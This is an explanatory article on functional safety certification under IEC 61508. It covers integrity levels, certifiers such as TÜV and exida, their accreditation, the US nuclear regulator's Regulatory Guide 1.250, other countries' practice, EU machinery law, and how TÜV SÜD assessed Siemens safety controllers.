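# Functional safety certification bodies and what their certificates attest

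## Safety functions, integrity levels and certificates

Functional safety is the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on equipment detecting a dangerous condition and acting on it. Companies that make such equipment often pay an outside organisation, called a certification body, to assess it against a standard, usually IEC 61508, and issue a certificate. TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and exida are among the best known certification bodies. A buyer who cannot inspect the design of a sensor or valve must rely mainly on the certificate and the maker's manual, so it matters exactly what the certificate attests.

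A safety function is an action that brings a machine or process to a safe state when a defined dangerous condition occurs. For example, if an outlet of a pressure vessel in an oil and gas plant blocks while the feed keeps coming, the pressure climbs and the vessel may burst. A pressure sensor on the vessel sends its reading to a safety controller, a programmable controller built to carry out safety functions and detect its own faults. When the reading passes a set limit, the controller signals a shut-off valve on the feed line, which closes. Closing the valve at high pressure is the safety function, and the sensor, controller and valve are its elements. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a text for engineering students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), works through a very similar arrangement. Engineers also call the controller a logic solver and the valve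 a final element, the terms used in NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*.

Most of the time this equipment does nothing visible. The valve may stand open for years and seize in that position without affecting production. Some faults are noticeable because the valve closes when it should not or the controller's diagnostics raise an alarm. The more worrying faults are dangerous and undetected, meaning that they disable the safety function and the diagnostics miss them. According to lecture notes from NTNU, such a fault comes to light only during a proof test, which is a periodic test meant to reveal failures that diagnostics miss, or during a real demand, which here means a rise in pressure.

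### Random and systematic failures

A broken spring in the valve is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular spring will break, but someone who observes a thousand of them can estimate how many will break each year. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design, software, manufacture or use. For example, an engineer may have set the trip limit above the pressure the vessel can bear, or a programmer may have mishandled a rare combination of inputs. Every copy of the product then has the same flaw, so a second identical sensor fitted as a backup gives no protection against it.

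All software failures result from mistakes. As Goble (2003) wrote in *Reliable Safety PLC Software*, "Software does not wear out." The flaw is there from the first day, and the program fails every time the right combination of timing and data occurs.

Statistics work well for physical failures such as broken springs, but badly for systematic failures, which come from mistakes. The draft of the standard's next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (iTeh Standards, 2025), states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The same passage nonetheless lets a developer treat the numerical target for a safety function as achieved once all the standard's requirements are met. This is a convention about what counts as enough care, and no one has measured the underlying probability.

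### The four integrity levels

The required reliability of the pressure trip depends on the plant. A risk analysis estimates how often the pressure would rise dangerously, what a burst would do, and how much of that risk other protections already remove. The remaining risk determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability, with SIL 4 the strictest.

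Each level corresponds to a band of failure probability, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. If it has to act no more than about once a year ("low demand"), the measure is PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. If it acts more often, or works continuously as part of normal operation, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

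| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A pressure trip with a PFDavg of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band and fails on average once in 200 demands. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the trip will fail to stop it about once in 200 years. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a function that reliable. Many railway signalling functions are nevertheless rated SIL 4.

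The level also determines how much work the developers must do, which is how the standard tries to deal with mistakes. For instance, the required thoroughness of project management and of documentation at each development step is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. The level restricts the hardware too. In Lundteigen's version of the vessel, which has a SIL 2 requirement, a single controller and a single valve are acceptable but a single pressure transmitter is not, because 15 per cent of its failures would be dangerous and undetected. For a device this complex, the rules that Lundteigen applies allow no more than 10 per cent at SIL 2 unless a second device is installed alongside it. The design therefore needs two transmitters even before its PFDavg is calculated.

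Strictly, a SIL applies to the complete safety function. A "SIL 3 sensor" is trade shorthand for a sensor that someone judges suitable for use in a SIL 3 function.

### Failure probability of a single device

The formula that links a device's failure rate to its PFDavg is short enough to derive here. Let λDU be the rate of dangerous undetected failures of a single valve, and let technicians test the valve every T hours. Just after a successful test the probability that the valve is in a failed state is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λDU × t), which is very nearly λDU × t as long as that product is small. The probability therefore climbs in an almost straight line until the next test, reaches about λDU × T, and drops back to zero. The average height of such a sawtooth is half its peak:

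PFDavg = λDU × T / 2

Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives one dangerous undetected failure per million hours as a typical order of magnitude. That is 1,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), the unit most data sheets use. A valve with this failure rate that is tested every year, or 8,760 hours, has a PFDavg of about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the plant tests the same valve only every three years, the PFDavg rises to about 0.013, which is SIL 1. In a real function, the sensor and the controller add their own probabilities to the valve's, so the margin is thinner than these figures suggest.

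The formula rests on several assumptions, some sounder than others. The straight-line approximation is harmless. Even when λDU × T reaches 0.1, it gives 0.05, which is slightly more cautious than the exact average of 0.048. Leaving out the failures that diagnostics detect is also reasonable, provided that someone repairs them within hours. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which holds for a valve only after its early defects have passed and before it wears out, so the owner must replace it in time.

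The weakest assumption is that every proof test finds every dangerous undetected failure and that the repair leaves the device as good as new. A technician who checks that a valve closes on an idle line learns little about whether it closes against full flow. Lundteigen (2007), in lecture slides on a Norwegian calculation method, includes a separate term for failures that a functional test cannot reveal and notes that they are often systematic. The simple formula omits this term, so its result is too optimistic where such failures exist.

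### IEC 61508 and its relatives

The bands and the rules behind them come from IEC 61508, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose national committees agree on standards for electrical and electronic equipment. It first appeared in 1998 and has seven parts. Anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four, which cover general requirements, hardware, software and definitions. The other three contain guidance and worked methods.

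The IEC meant IEC 61508 both as a standard to use directly and as a parent for standards in particular industries. Manufacturers mostly use the parent, since the same pressure sensor may end up in a refinery or on a ship. Plant owners and the engineering firms that build for them use IEC 61511, the version for process plants, which largely assumes that someone has already qualified the individual devices. The IEC's 2026 pack of the IEC 61511 series still contains the 2016 text of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. The version for machinery is IEC 62061, and the IEC published its edition 2.2 in March 2026. Machine builders may instead use ISO 13849, which they were already using widely when IEC 62061 first came out.

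The IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, on 30 April 2010. Ladkin (2022) announced the committee draft of the third edition to a system safety mailing list that October, in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, saying it was out for comment and would make some people "very unhappy". National committees finished voting on a revised draft of Part 1 in May 2025. DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's national standards body, dates the registration of the final text of Part 2 to 29 May 2026. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an online catalogue entry that still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

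Two of the listed changes in Part 1 are directly relevant to certificates. The new text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves, a grade for how well the element's development guarded against mistakes. It also specifies how independent the people who check the work must be. For software, Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after the program is changed.

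### Assessment is compulsory, a certificate is not

IEC 61508 does not require a certificate. It requires an element that claims compliance to have a functional safety assessment, which is an independent judgement of whether functional safety has been achieved, and a safety manual, in which the manufacturer states the conditions under which the safety claims hold. The 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British committee on the standard, therefore concludes in its guidance *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) that a product with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply.

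The word "certificate" has no legal protection in this field, so anyone may issue one, with or without evidence. It may cover the whole standard or only a few clauses that the manufacturer and the certification body have agreed on. The IEC does not vouch for products itself. Accreditation, which formally recognizes a certification body as competent and impartial, is voluntary.

The manufacturer, the buyer or a third party can carry out the required assessment. A manufacturer can use people who are independent of the design team. They have the best access to the design, but also the most obvious reason to be lenient. A buyer can also assess the product, and IEC 61511 allows a plant owner to use a device without a certificate if the owner can document enough satisfactory prior use of it. But a buyer seldom gets to read the maker's source code or confidential design files, and few plants run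 enough copies of one device to learn much from their own records. A third party, which neither makes nor buys the product, can review the confidential files once on behalf of all the customers, and the certificate is the public record of that review.

The 61508 Association agrees that it makes sense to assess elements in this way but warns against relying on the result. It describes certification as "neither sufficient nor necessary" for showing that a product is free enough of systematic failures. Part of its argument is that certification has to stop at some level of component. The failure rates on a certificate come from an FMEDA, a part-by-part calculation that usually draws on a database of standard components that nobody expects to be certified. If engineers can build a sound case for a complex device from uncertified parts, the Association reasons, they can do the same for a safety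 system. The logic seems right, but in practice the buyer needs staff who can do the work. Goble makes the commercial case for certification, arguing that certified software spares the user a great deal of expensive testing over the life of the product. He was a partner at exida, which had an interest in that conclusion, though the saving is easy to believe.

The certificate of a sensor or controller does not replace the assessment of the plant that uses it. Lundteigen lists five stages at which IEC 61511 proposes such an assessment. One is mandatory before start-up and another at intervals during operation, for example every five years. For each assessment, one or two people prepare for a few days, spend a day or two on site, and spot-check the main documents. They do not have time to examine the controller in detail, so the plant's assessment relies on the certification body's work, including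 any omissions.

### How certification began

Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, whose behaviour an engineer could follow on a wiring diagram. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that they were suitable for this role. Lundteigen recounts their arguments that software was harder to verify than wiring and too easy to change, and that a software fault could stay hidden until a rare condition triggered it. There was also no accepted way to develop such software. A plant owner had no practical way to settle these doubts about a sealed controller from a supplier.

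Certification developed around logic solvers, which two of the German TÜV companies, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, began to certify in the 1990s. The TÜV companies are separate, so a certificate from one is not a certificate from the others. IEC 61508 provided an international standard for this work in 1998, and exida later became a certification body too. Goble wrote in 2003 that most safety controllers had certified software.

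Certification has since spread from controllers to sensors and valves, and to the parts within a product. The 61508 Association notes that software modules now have their own certificates, as do compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. A single sensor may therefore depend on several certificates, each from a different certification body.

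## Certification bodies and the organisations that supervise them

TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and exida issue most of the certificates under IEC 61508. The US nuclear industry found this when it looked into relying on their certificates, and it presented its findings in July 2022 to a committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital I&C Subcommittee* (2022), contains an unusually frank discussion of how well the certifiers are supervised.

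### The main certifiers

TÜV is short for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. Owners of steam boilers in nineteenth-century Germany founded the first ones to inspect the boilers and prevent explosions. Today, one such association owns TÜV Rheinland AG in Cologne, an association and a foundation own TÜV SÜD AG in Munich, and several associations own TÜV NORD AG in Hanover. All three are German share companies, though none trades on a stock exchange. They compete for customers, and each has its own procedures and accreditation. Functional safety is a small part of their work. They also inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants, test consumer goods and run training courses.

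exida is younger and much more specialised. William Goble and Rainer Faller, a former TÜV engineer, founded it in 1999, and the American company, exida.com LLC, has its headquarters in Pennsylvania. Besides certifying products, it trains engineers, advises manufacturers, sells software for safety calculations and publishes failure-rate data. When NRC staff wanted to learn how certification works, they took exida's courses and watched its assessors. That was a sensible way to learn, though it meant that the regulator got much of its education from a company whose certificates it was deciding whether to trust.

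Several smaller competitors also certify to IEC 61508, including TÜV NORD, SGS-TÜV Saar, CSA Group and UL Solutions. UL Solutions is an American testing company that has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, and its main shareholder is a non-profit organisation.

The industry's slides for the 2022 meeting give market shares from the ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm, for 2004 to 2014. Measured by revenue, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD together certified 56 per cent of safety controllers and exida 44 per cent. For field devices such as sensors and valves, exida certified 62 per cent and the two TÜV firms 38 per cent. Each pair adds up to 100, so the figures evidently leave out other certifiers. They are also more than ten years old. Still, most certificates a buyer of safety equipment sees will come from a handful of firms, and a flaw in how one of them works could affect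 a large part of the market.

### The rules for an accredited certifier

A certifier that wants accreditation has to meet ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Certifiers of organic food use it too, as it is not specific to functional safety. *Comparison of an ISO 17065 Accreditation to a Commercial Grade Dedication*, a working document from the US nuclear project, compares the standard clause by clause with the checklist that nuclear utilities use to audit a supplier.

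Many of the clauses concern the contract with the manufacturer. The contract must be legally enforceable and oblige the manufacturer to keep production in line with what the certifier assessed. The manufacturer must report without delay any change that affects its ability to meet the requirements, keep a record of complaints, and stop advertising the certificate once it is no longer valid.

Other clauses bar anyone who carried out an evaluation from reviewing its results or deciding whether to issue the certificate. If the evaluators find faults, they tell the manufacturer, which can correct the faults and go through the evaluation again. The certifier must turn down work it lacks the competence to do. Any testing, whether in-house or by an outside laboratory, must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories.

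The standard also includes rules meant to protect the certifier's impartiality. The certifier must have a formal mechanism, often a committee, that gives interested parties balanced representation. This group has the right to act independently if top management ignores its advice. The certifier must also explain on request how it makes its money, and must be able to cover its liabilities.

The technical substance is in the certifier's scheme, the procedures and checklists that turn the requirements of IEC 61508 into questions an assessor can put to a manufacturer. ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to have a scheme and to involve competent people in interpreting the technical standard, but it does not supply the questions. The 61508 Association notes that there is no globally recognised approach to certification under IEC 61508. Two accredited certifiers may therefore examine the same controller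 differently, and both may be following the rules.

### Accreditation bodies and their audits

National accreditation bodies decide whether a certifier meets ISO/IEC 17065. DAkkS accredits the German TÜV companies, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits exida in the United States, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits certifiers in Britain. EU law allows each member state only one such body, which may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it supervises. In the United States, several organisations offer accreditation.

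An accreditation has a defined scope. A certifier accredited for electrical safety, for example, may still issue functional safety certificates that nobody supervises. A buyer therefore has to check that the certifier's scope includes IEC 61508, usually by looking it up in the accreditation body's register. An accredited certifier should also name its accreditation body on the certificate.

According to the transcript, ANAB audits exida every year, on a two-year renewal cycle. Its auditors read exida's procedures and, under non-disclosure agreements, a selection of its files on certified products, but they do not reassess the products. They leave a list of open items and check the following year whether exida has closed them.

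The 61508 Association also says that accreditation audits are intermittent and rely on sampling, and that mistakes and poor culture can occur in any organisation. It adds that many unaccredited certificates are of good quality. That may well be true, but a buyer usually cannot tell which ones. With an accredited certificate, someone outside the certifier has at least looked at some of the certifier's work.

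The national accreditation bodies review each other, with no world authority above them. Those that pass sign an agreement to recognise each other's accreditations. At the time of the American project, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this system for certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran it for laboratories. A single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over from both at the start of 2026. Older guidance, including the American nuclear guidance, still refers to the IAF.

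### The American nuclear test of the system

Few buyers check whether an accreditation is reliable, but the American nuclear industry did so to save itself a great deal of work. A US plant can buy safety equipment from a supplier whose quality programme meets the NRC's own rules, but the number of such suppliers fell in the early 1990s. It can also buy an ordinary commercial product and show that it is just as good, which is called commercial-grade dedication. For a digital device, the plant normally sends specialists to survey how the manufacturer designed the product, tested it and tracked its errors.

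Manufacturers disliked these visits. A plant might want only a few recorders or controllers but still expect to see the company's development files. Dennis Bley, a consultant to the advisory committee, summed it up as "a lot of overhead for not much revenue". Yet the same manufacturers were already opening their files to certifiers. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed that a plant be allowed to use the certificate in place of its own survey. An early draft of its guidance, *NEI 17-06* (2017), lists reduced cost as one of the benefits.

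The NRC had already set a precedent by accepting accreditation in place of surveys of the laboratories that calibrate and test equipment, as Nuclear Energy Institute (2020) pointed out in slides for the regulator. But a functional safety certifier's work is much harder to check from outside than a calibration laboratory's. The laboratory measures an instrument against a reference, and somebody else can repeat the measurement, while the certifier has to judge whether a company developed its software carefully enough.

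*Comparison of an ISO 17065 Accreditation to a Commercial Grade Dedication* approached the question by listing six ways in which a certifier's conclusions could go wrong:

- its staff are not qualified
- the outside firms it uses are not qualified
- its standards, procedures or scheme are wrong for the job
- the information from the manufacturer is wrong
- the product changes after certification
- the certifier is too badly organised to work consistently

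The document concludes that accreditation deals adequately with all of these except the third. It was unclear how an accreditation team could tell whether a certifier's scheme really covered the requirements of IEC 61508. The conclusion on the fourth point looks too favourable. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the certifier to collect enough information, but an auditor who samples a few files is unlikely to notice that a manufacturer's failure data are wrong.

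NRC staff had similar doubts. In comments on a draft of NEI 17-06, they asked for objective evidence of how an accreditation body evaluates technical requirements, and suggested that NEI arrange for them to watch a certifier at work. They also asked how failures in the field would affect the amount of oversight.

### What the observers found

In October 2019 two NRC engineers, David Rahn and Jonathan Ortega-Luciano, attended ANAB's reaccreditation of exida. Rahn told the advisory committee that ANAB had been very thorough on management controls but "weak on covering the technical criteria" in Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, the parts on hardware and software. The auditors paid more attention to whether exida's staff were qualified than to whether exida checked that a product's design, development and testing were sound.

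This finding was about ANAB, and Rahn did not think exida's own work was poor. He described both exida and TÜV as very thorough in identifying what the standard demands, and recalled that exida's checklist had more than 500 items. But the accreditation gave an outsider little basis for knowing that the work was thorough. If exida's checklist had left out an important requirement, the audit Rahn watched might not have revealed the omission.

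NEI and the NRC staff responded with a supplementary checklist on the technical content of a certifier's scheme, which became Appendix D of NEI 17-06. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 17-06 Changes* (2021), a set of slides, calls the checklist a "compensating measure". NEI and the NRC went through it directly with exida. ANAB then added the checklist to its accreditation process so that its later audits would cover the same points.

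NRC's *The Vendor Times*, a newsletter on the agency's inspections of suppliers, reports that NRC staff watched ANAB evaluate exida twice more, by video in November 2020 and again in November 2021. The staff were satisfied with what they saw. The guidance that followed describes certification by exida, or by another ANAB-accredited certifier, as a reliable way to check the qualities in question.

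It is encouraging that outsiders found a weakness and the accreditation body corrected it. But ANAB had been accrediting exida without this depth of technical checking until a customer with unusual influence asked to watch, and most buyers could not have arranged such a visit. The evidence also covers only one pair of organisations. In its slides for the 2022 meeting, NEI listed the next observation of ANAB and exida as due in 2024 and the date for TÜV as still "to be determined". The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, had studied TÜV's certification work and judged the accreditation system trustworthy. But it had judged accreditation in general just as favourably, and Rahn's visit showed that this judgement needed qualifying.

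### Who checks the checkers

Charles Brown, who chaired the 2022 meeting and came from the US Navy's nuclear programme, wanted to know whether anybody audited the accreditation body's method or whether its review of exida was a matter of procedure. He later called this the problem of "who's checking the checkers that's checking the checkers".

Andrew Nack, presenting for NEI, pointed first to peer review through the IAF, in which national accreditation bodies examine each other's work. This is a real check, but it probably doesn't address Brown's concern. An accreditation body supervises certifiers in dozens of fields, and a foreign reviewer has even less reason to examine the software requirements of IEC 61508 than ANAB's own auditors had. Peer review was already in place when Rahn found ANAB's technical coverage weak.

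Vicki Bier, a committee member, thought the question deserved serious attention even if it had no "magic answer". She warned that a supervisor can become captive to the organisations it accredits, as had happened with the big accounting firms.

NEI's other answer was that the nuclear industry would act as a backstop by observing the accreditation process every three years. Brown saw a conflict of interest, because a plant that has already installed certified equipment does not want to discover that the certifier is doing a bad job, which would put its own equipment in doubt. Warren Odess-Gillett, who also spoke for the industry, replied that the industry aimed to hand the task to the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC), through which utilities jointly audit their suppliers. Brown accepted this as reasonable. However, NUPIC had little interest until the NRC endorsed the method,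 so the NRC was being asked to endorse it before anyone could promise that NUPIC would take part.

Eric Benner, an NRC director, argued that the plant had good reason to be careful because it would receive the violation if anyone in the chain neglected their duties. This risk does more to discourage a plant from concealing a problem it knows about than to make it look for problems.

The discussion ended with two checks on certifiers that do not depend on auditors. Nack argued that certifiers depend on their reputation. Rahn added that people hear about it when a product fails much more often than predicted, so a certifier cannot hide poor work forever. Rahn's point is strongest for common hardware failures. Rare software faults, which most need careful assessment, take much longer to show up in use.

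### Regulatory Guide 1.250

On 3 November 2022, the NRC endorsed NEI 17-06, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.250, *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*. The guide describes one method that NRC staff consider acceptable, and plants may use others.

Under the guide, a certificate can support only the dependability of a digital device, which is one of three groups into which American practice divides the device's important properties. The other two are physical characteristics, such as dimensions and connections, and performance characteristics, such as accuracy and response time. Dependability covers properties that testing and inspection alone cannot establish, because they depend heavily on how the manufacturer developed the product. They include the quality of the software, the device's ability to detect its own faults, and its behaviour when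 something fails. For these properties, the certificate in effect replaces a visit that the manufacturer did not want.

The plant, or the company that prepares the equipment for it, still has a good deal to do:

1. It gets the safety manual and confirms with the certifier that the certificate is genuine and still valid.
2. It checks that the certifier has accreditation for ISO/IEC 17065 with IEC 61508 in its scope, from an accreditation body that belongs to the international agreement.
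3. It checks that the certified systematic capability is high enough, and that the certified safety function covers what the plant wants the device to do.
4. It tests the physical and performance characteristics in the usual way, and deals separately with conditions such as earthquakes and electromagnetic interference.
5. It requires the manufacturer to report any condition that affects safety.

The first of these precautions matters because people have reportedly sold components on eBay with supposed SIL certificates. NRC staff heard of this while watching certifiers at work. A real certificate number would not help a plant if the component were counterfeit, so the plant also needs to know where the hardware came from.

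Under the guide, the certifier is a service supplier, and the plant has to evaluate it like any other supplier. In the version that NRC staff gave the advisory committee in September 2022, several plants may share one evaluation, but each remains responsible for its adequacy. NEI wanted the option to observe certifiers less often if the first results were good, but the NRC refused and kept the interval at three years. The NRC also knew that some certifiers were unaccredited and declined to endorse their certificates.

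The NRC reviewed only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. If a manufacturer gets a certificate under a later edition, the plant must itself verify that the requirements relevant to dependability have not changed in substance. This condition will soon matter more, because once the third edition is out, plants will have to make that comparison or wait for the NRC to do so.

By the July 2022 meeting, nobody in the US nuclear industry had used a certificate in this way. NEI was looking for pilot projects and expected the first ones to be simple, perhaps replacing an old analogue transmitter with a digital one. It predicted in its slides that three observations of accreditation bodies and certifiers would replace hundreds of separate surveys. Separate surveys are wasteful and uneven, but a mistake by one survey team affects only one plant's purchase, while a gap that the observers overlook in a certifier's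 scheme affects every plant that relies on that certifier.

### How other nuclear regulators treat certificates

Practice differs in other countries. Guerra, Hinde and Phillips (2022), of the consultancy Adelard, surveyed it for Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research company, in *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components*. Adelard has experience of justifying commercial devices for nuclear plants, and the survey concentrated on fairly simple equipment such as pressure transmitters. The table summarises their findings, with the American method for comparison.

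| Country | Weight of a certificate | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Can replace the survey of the manufacturer for dependability | Tests of physical and performance characteristics; observation of the accreditation process |
| Finland | With the safety manual, usually enough to support the case for a commercial device in a safety-related role | Tests of the whole device; a review of the supplier's quality system for safety-critical uses |
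| Sweden | No formal role, though the documents behind it help | Operating experience, and information from the manufacturer about development |
| United Kingdom | Supporting evidence, neither necessary nor sufficient | A detailed assessment of development, plus independent checks |
| France | Can support the approval of simple devices | An audit of the designer |
| Canada | Helps with one of four routes to approval | An assessment against a national standard, including failure analysis for the particular use |

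Of these approaches, the British one is the strictest about evidence. The regulator expects two independent arguments for a device that depends on software. The first must show that the manufacturer developed the device well, and the industry usually builds this argument with Emphasis, a questionnaire derived from IEC 61508. Assessors need access to the manufacturer's design documents and quality records, so British plants have the same difficulty getting access that led the Americans to use certificates. The second argument rests on checks by people independent of the supplier. A certificate can contribute to either argument, but usually only in a limited way to the second.

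Some certificates rest on an examination of how the manufacturer developed the product, while others rest largely on a record of satisfactory operation, known as "proven in use". Experts at a Swedish plant told Guerra and colleagues that the second kind would generally help them more, because operating experience is the most important part of their own assessment. The French code excludes certificates of the second kind, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also prefers those that rest on development. The French position seems safer for software, because a long record without failures is weak evidence of how a device will behave under new conditions, and a nuclear plant may expose it to such conditions.

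France and the United States also check different organisations. The Americans check the accreditation body, ANAB, in order to trust the certifier. The French operator audits the development process and software architecture of the company that designed the device, even when a suitable certificate exists. This costs more for each product and needs the manufacturer's cooperation, but it can reveal something the certifier overlooked in a particular device, which an observation of ANAB could do only by chance.

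Despite these differences, Guerra and colleagues found no sector, nuclear or otherwise, that relies on a certificate without further review. British oil and gas companies come closest to ordinary commercial practice. They expect new devices to have a certificate and a safety manual, but still require a functional safety assessment. Nuclear plants have more money and stricter regulators than most buyers of safety controllers, so buyers who are less cautious are not necessarily careless. Still, the nuclear plants' caution suggests that specialists who look closely at certificates tend to treat them as evidence to examine, and seldom consider them sufficient on their own.

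### Where EU law requires a third party

Manufacturers usually choose whether to hire a certifier, but in a few cases the law requires them to use one. EU product law reserves certain assessments for notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated for the purpose and reported to the European Commission. The large TÜV companies act as notified bodies and also offer voluntary certification. The two roles are legally distinct, so an IEC 61508 certificate from one of these companies is not an EU type-examination certificate, even if the same engineers did the work.

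Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, from 20 January 2027, a date set by a correction to the published regulation. Both laws cover machines and safety components sold separately for use in them, such as a safety controller for a factory robot. The trip on a pressure vessel in a refinery generally comes under other rules, including those for pressure equipment.

Even for machinery, most safety controllers do not need a notified body. The regulation lists "logic units to ensure safety functions", the legal term that covers safety controllers, in Part B of its Annex I, alongside devices that detect people, such as light curtains. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards, or common specifications set by the Commission, that cover all the relevant legal requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that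 the Commission has listed as a way of showing compliance with the law. Manufacturers that do not meet this condition must use a notified body. The old directive treats these products in much the same way.

The Machinery Directive's list of harmonised standards includes the European versions of two related machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, but not IEC 61508. A general IEC 61508 certificate may therefore be very good evidence about a controller, but the manufacturer may still have to do more to meet the directive's legal requirements.

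Part A of the same annex lists six categories for which self-assessment is never enough. Four are traditional machinery products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The first new category covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The second covers machines with such systems built in, if the systems have not already been put on the market separately, and the obligation applies only to the learning system. A camera that uses machine learning to recognise a person and stop a robot could fall into the first new category. Using machine learning only to sort parcels would not put a robot in either.

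The manufacturer of a Part A product can choose between three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines the design of a representative product, and the manufacturer is then responsible for making every copy match it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system, from design to final testing. In the third, it examines each product individually, which is practical only for single machines or very small series.

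The scope of the new categories will depend on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define. A system that keeps learning after installation clearly fits. A neural network that the manufacturer trains once and freezes before delivery is harder to classify, because it was produced by machine learning but no longer evolves. A narrow reading would leave many of the systems that companies are likely to sell outside the compulsory procedure, while a broad reading would require notified bodies to assess them all. Those bodies would then need a sound method for judging learned safety functions, which the legal duty to assess does not provide.

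## How a safety controller is assessed

Manufacturers and certifiers normally keep assessments private, but Siemens publishes TÜV SÜD's summary reports on some of its safety controllers. *Report to the Certificate Z10 16 06 20080 004* (Effenberger, 2019) covers SIMATIC S7 F/FH Systems, a family of controllers for chemical plants, offshore platforms and machinery. TÜV SÜD's *Report to the Certificate M6A 067803 0019 Rev. 00* (2019) covers a newer family, the SIMATIC Safety System. The detailed evidence is in separate technical reports, which TÜV SÜD does not have to publish.

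### Contract and scope

In April and May 2015, Siemens hired TÜV SÜD to test and certify the S7 F/FH controllers to the second edition of IEC 61508 at SIL 3, and to the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. The controllers were already certified under the first edition, and TÜV SÜD based its new report, first issued on 17 December 2015, on the report for that earlier certificate. This presumably saved months of work, but any mistakes in the old analysis could have carried over into the new one.

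The manufacturer submits a list of hardware and software with version numbers, and names the standards and safety level it is aiming for. The assessor and manufacturer then agree on what the certificate will cover. The certificate for the S7 F/FH covers two software packages and a set of modules. TÜV SÜD lists these in annexes, which it updates as versions change. Its equivalent list for the newer family, *Annex 1 of the Report to the Certificate Z10 067803 0020* (2020), had reached revision 1.20 by October of that year.

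Siemens's other modules count as "interference-free", meaning even if they fail, they cannot cause a fault in connected units. Engineers may install them beside the safety modules but may not use them for safety signals.

A surprising amount of software is outside the certificate's scope. The processor in the newer family runs an ordinary operating system, and engineers write S7 F/FH safety programs in Siemens's standard programming environment with a certified add-on. TÜV SÜD accepts this because the controller's own checks should catch any error the uncertified software introduces. That argument is reasonable for accidental faults, but it depends heavily on the checks having no gaps, since the assessors have not certified the software behind them.

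### The safety concept

The manufacturer next submits a safety requirements specification and a description of the architecture. These documents state what the controller must do, which faults it must detect and how quickly it must react.

In Siemens's design, a single processor runs the safety program in two different forms and compares the results. In the newer family, a special compiler adds the second form using a technique called coded processing. A fault in the processor or its memory should affect the two forms differently, so their results won't match. The output modules also monitor the processor, and each has two internal channels that check each other. If communication with the processor fails, an output module switches its outputs to zero.

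In the pressure trip described earlier, zero would close the shut-off valve. Effenberger states that the result holds only if zero is the safe state, so a fire pump that has to start in an emergency would need a different arrangement. The FH version has a second processor, not required for SIL 3, that keeps the plant running if the first one fails.

The assessor considers each possible fault in the controller's structure and asks how the controller would detect it and respond. For example, if the link to an input module fails, the processor gives the safety program either a zero or a substitute value that the plant's engineers have chosen. Those engineers must then program a suitable reaction, so the safety concept depends partly on people the assessor never meets.

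TÜV Rheinland calls this stage the concept inspection and carries it out while development is under way. TÜV NORD also analyses concepts and offers support during development. Early review makes sense because a flawed architecture is expensive to change once the software exists. But an assessor who has helped shape a concept may later find it hard to reject.

The review can also miss errors that the architecture was not designed to catch. If a plant engineer enters a trip limit of 80 bar instead of 8, both forms of the program use 80 and their results match. An omission from the specification can go unnoticed too, because the assessor mainly compares the design with the specification.

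### The development process

For the process audit, the manufacturer submits its safety plan, its procedures, records of reviews and tests, and evidence that its staff are competent. TÜV NORD's *Functional safety audits* describes an examination of the manufacturer's safety management and of each phase of the product's life. An assessor may pick one requirement and follow it through the design and the code to the test meant to confirm it. If a link between these steps is missing, the assessor records a finding that the manufacturer has to resolve.

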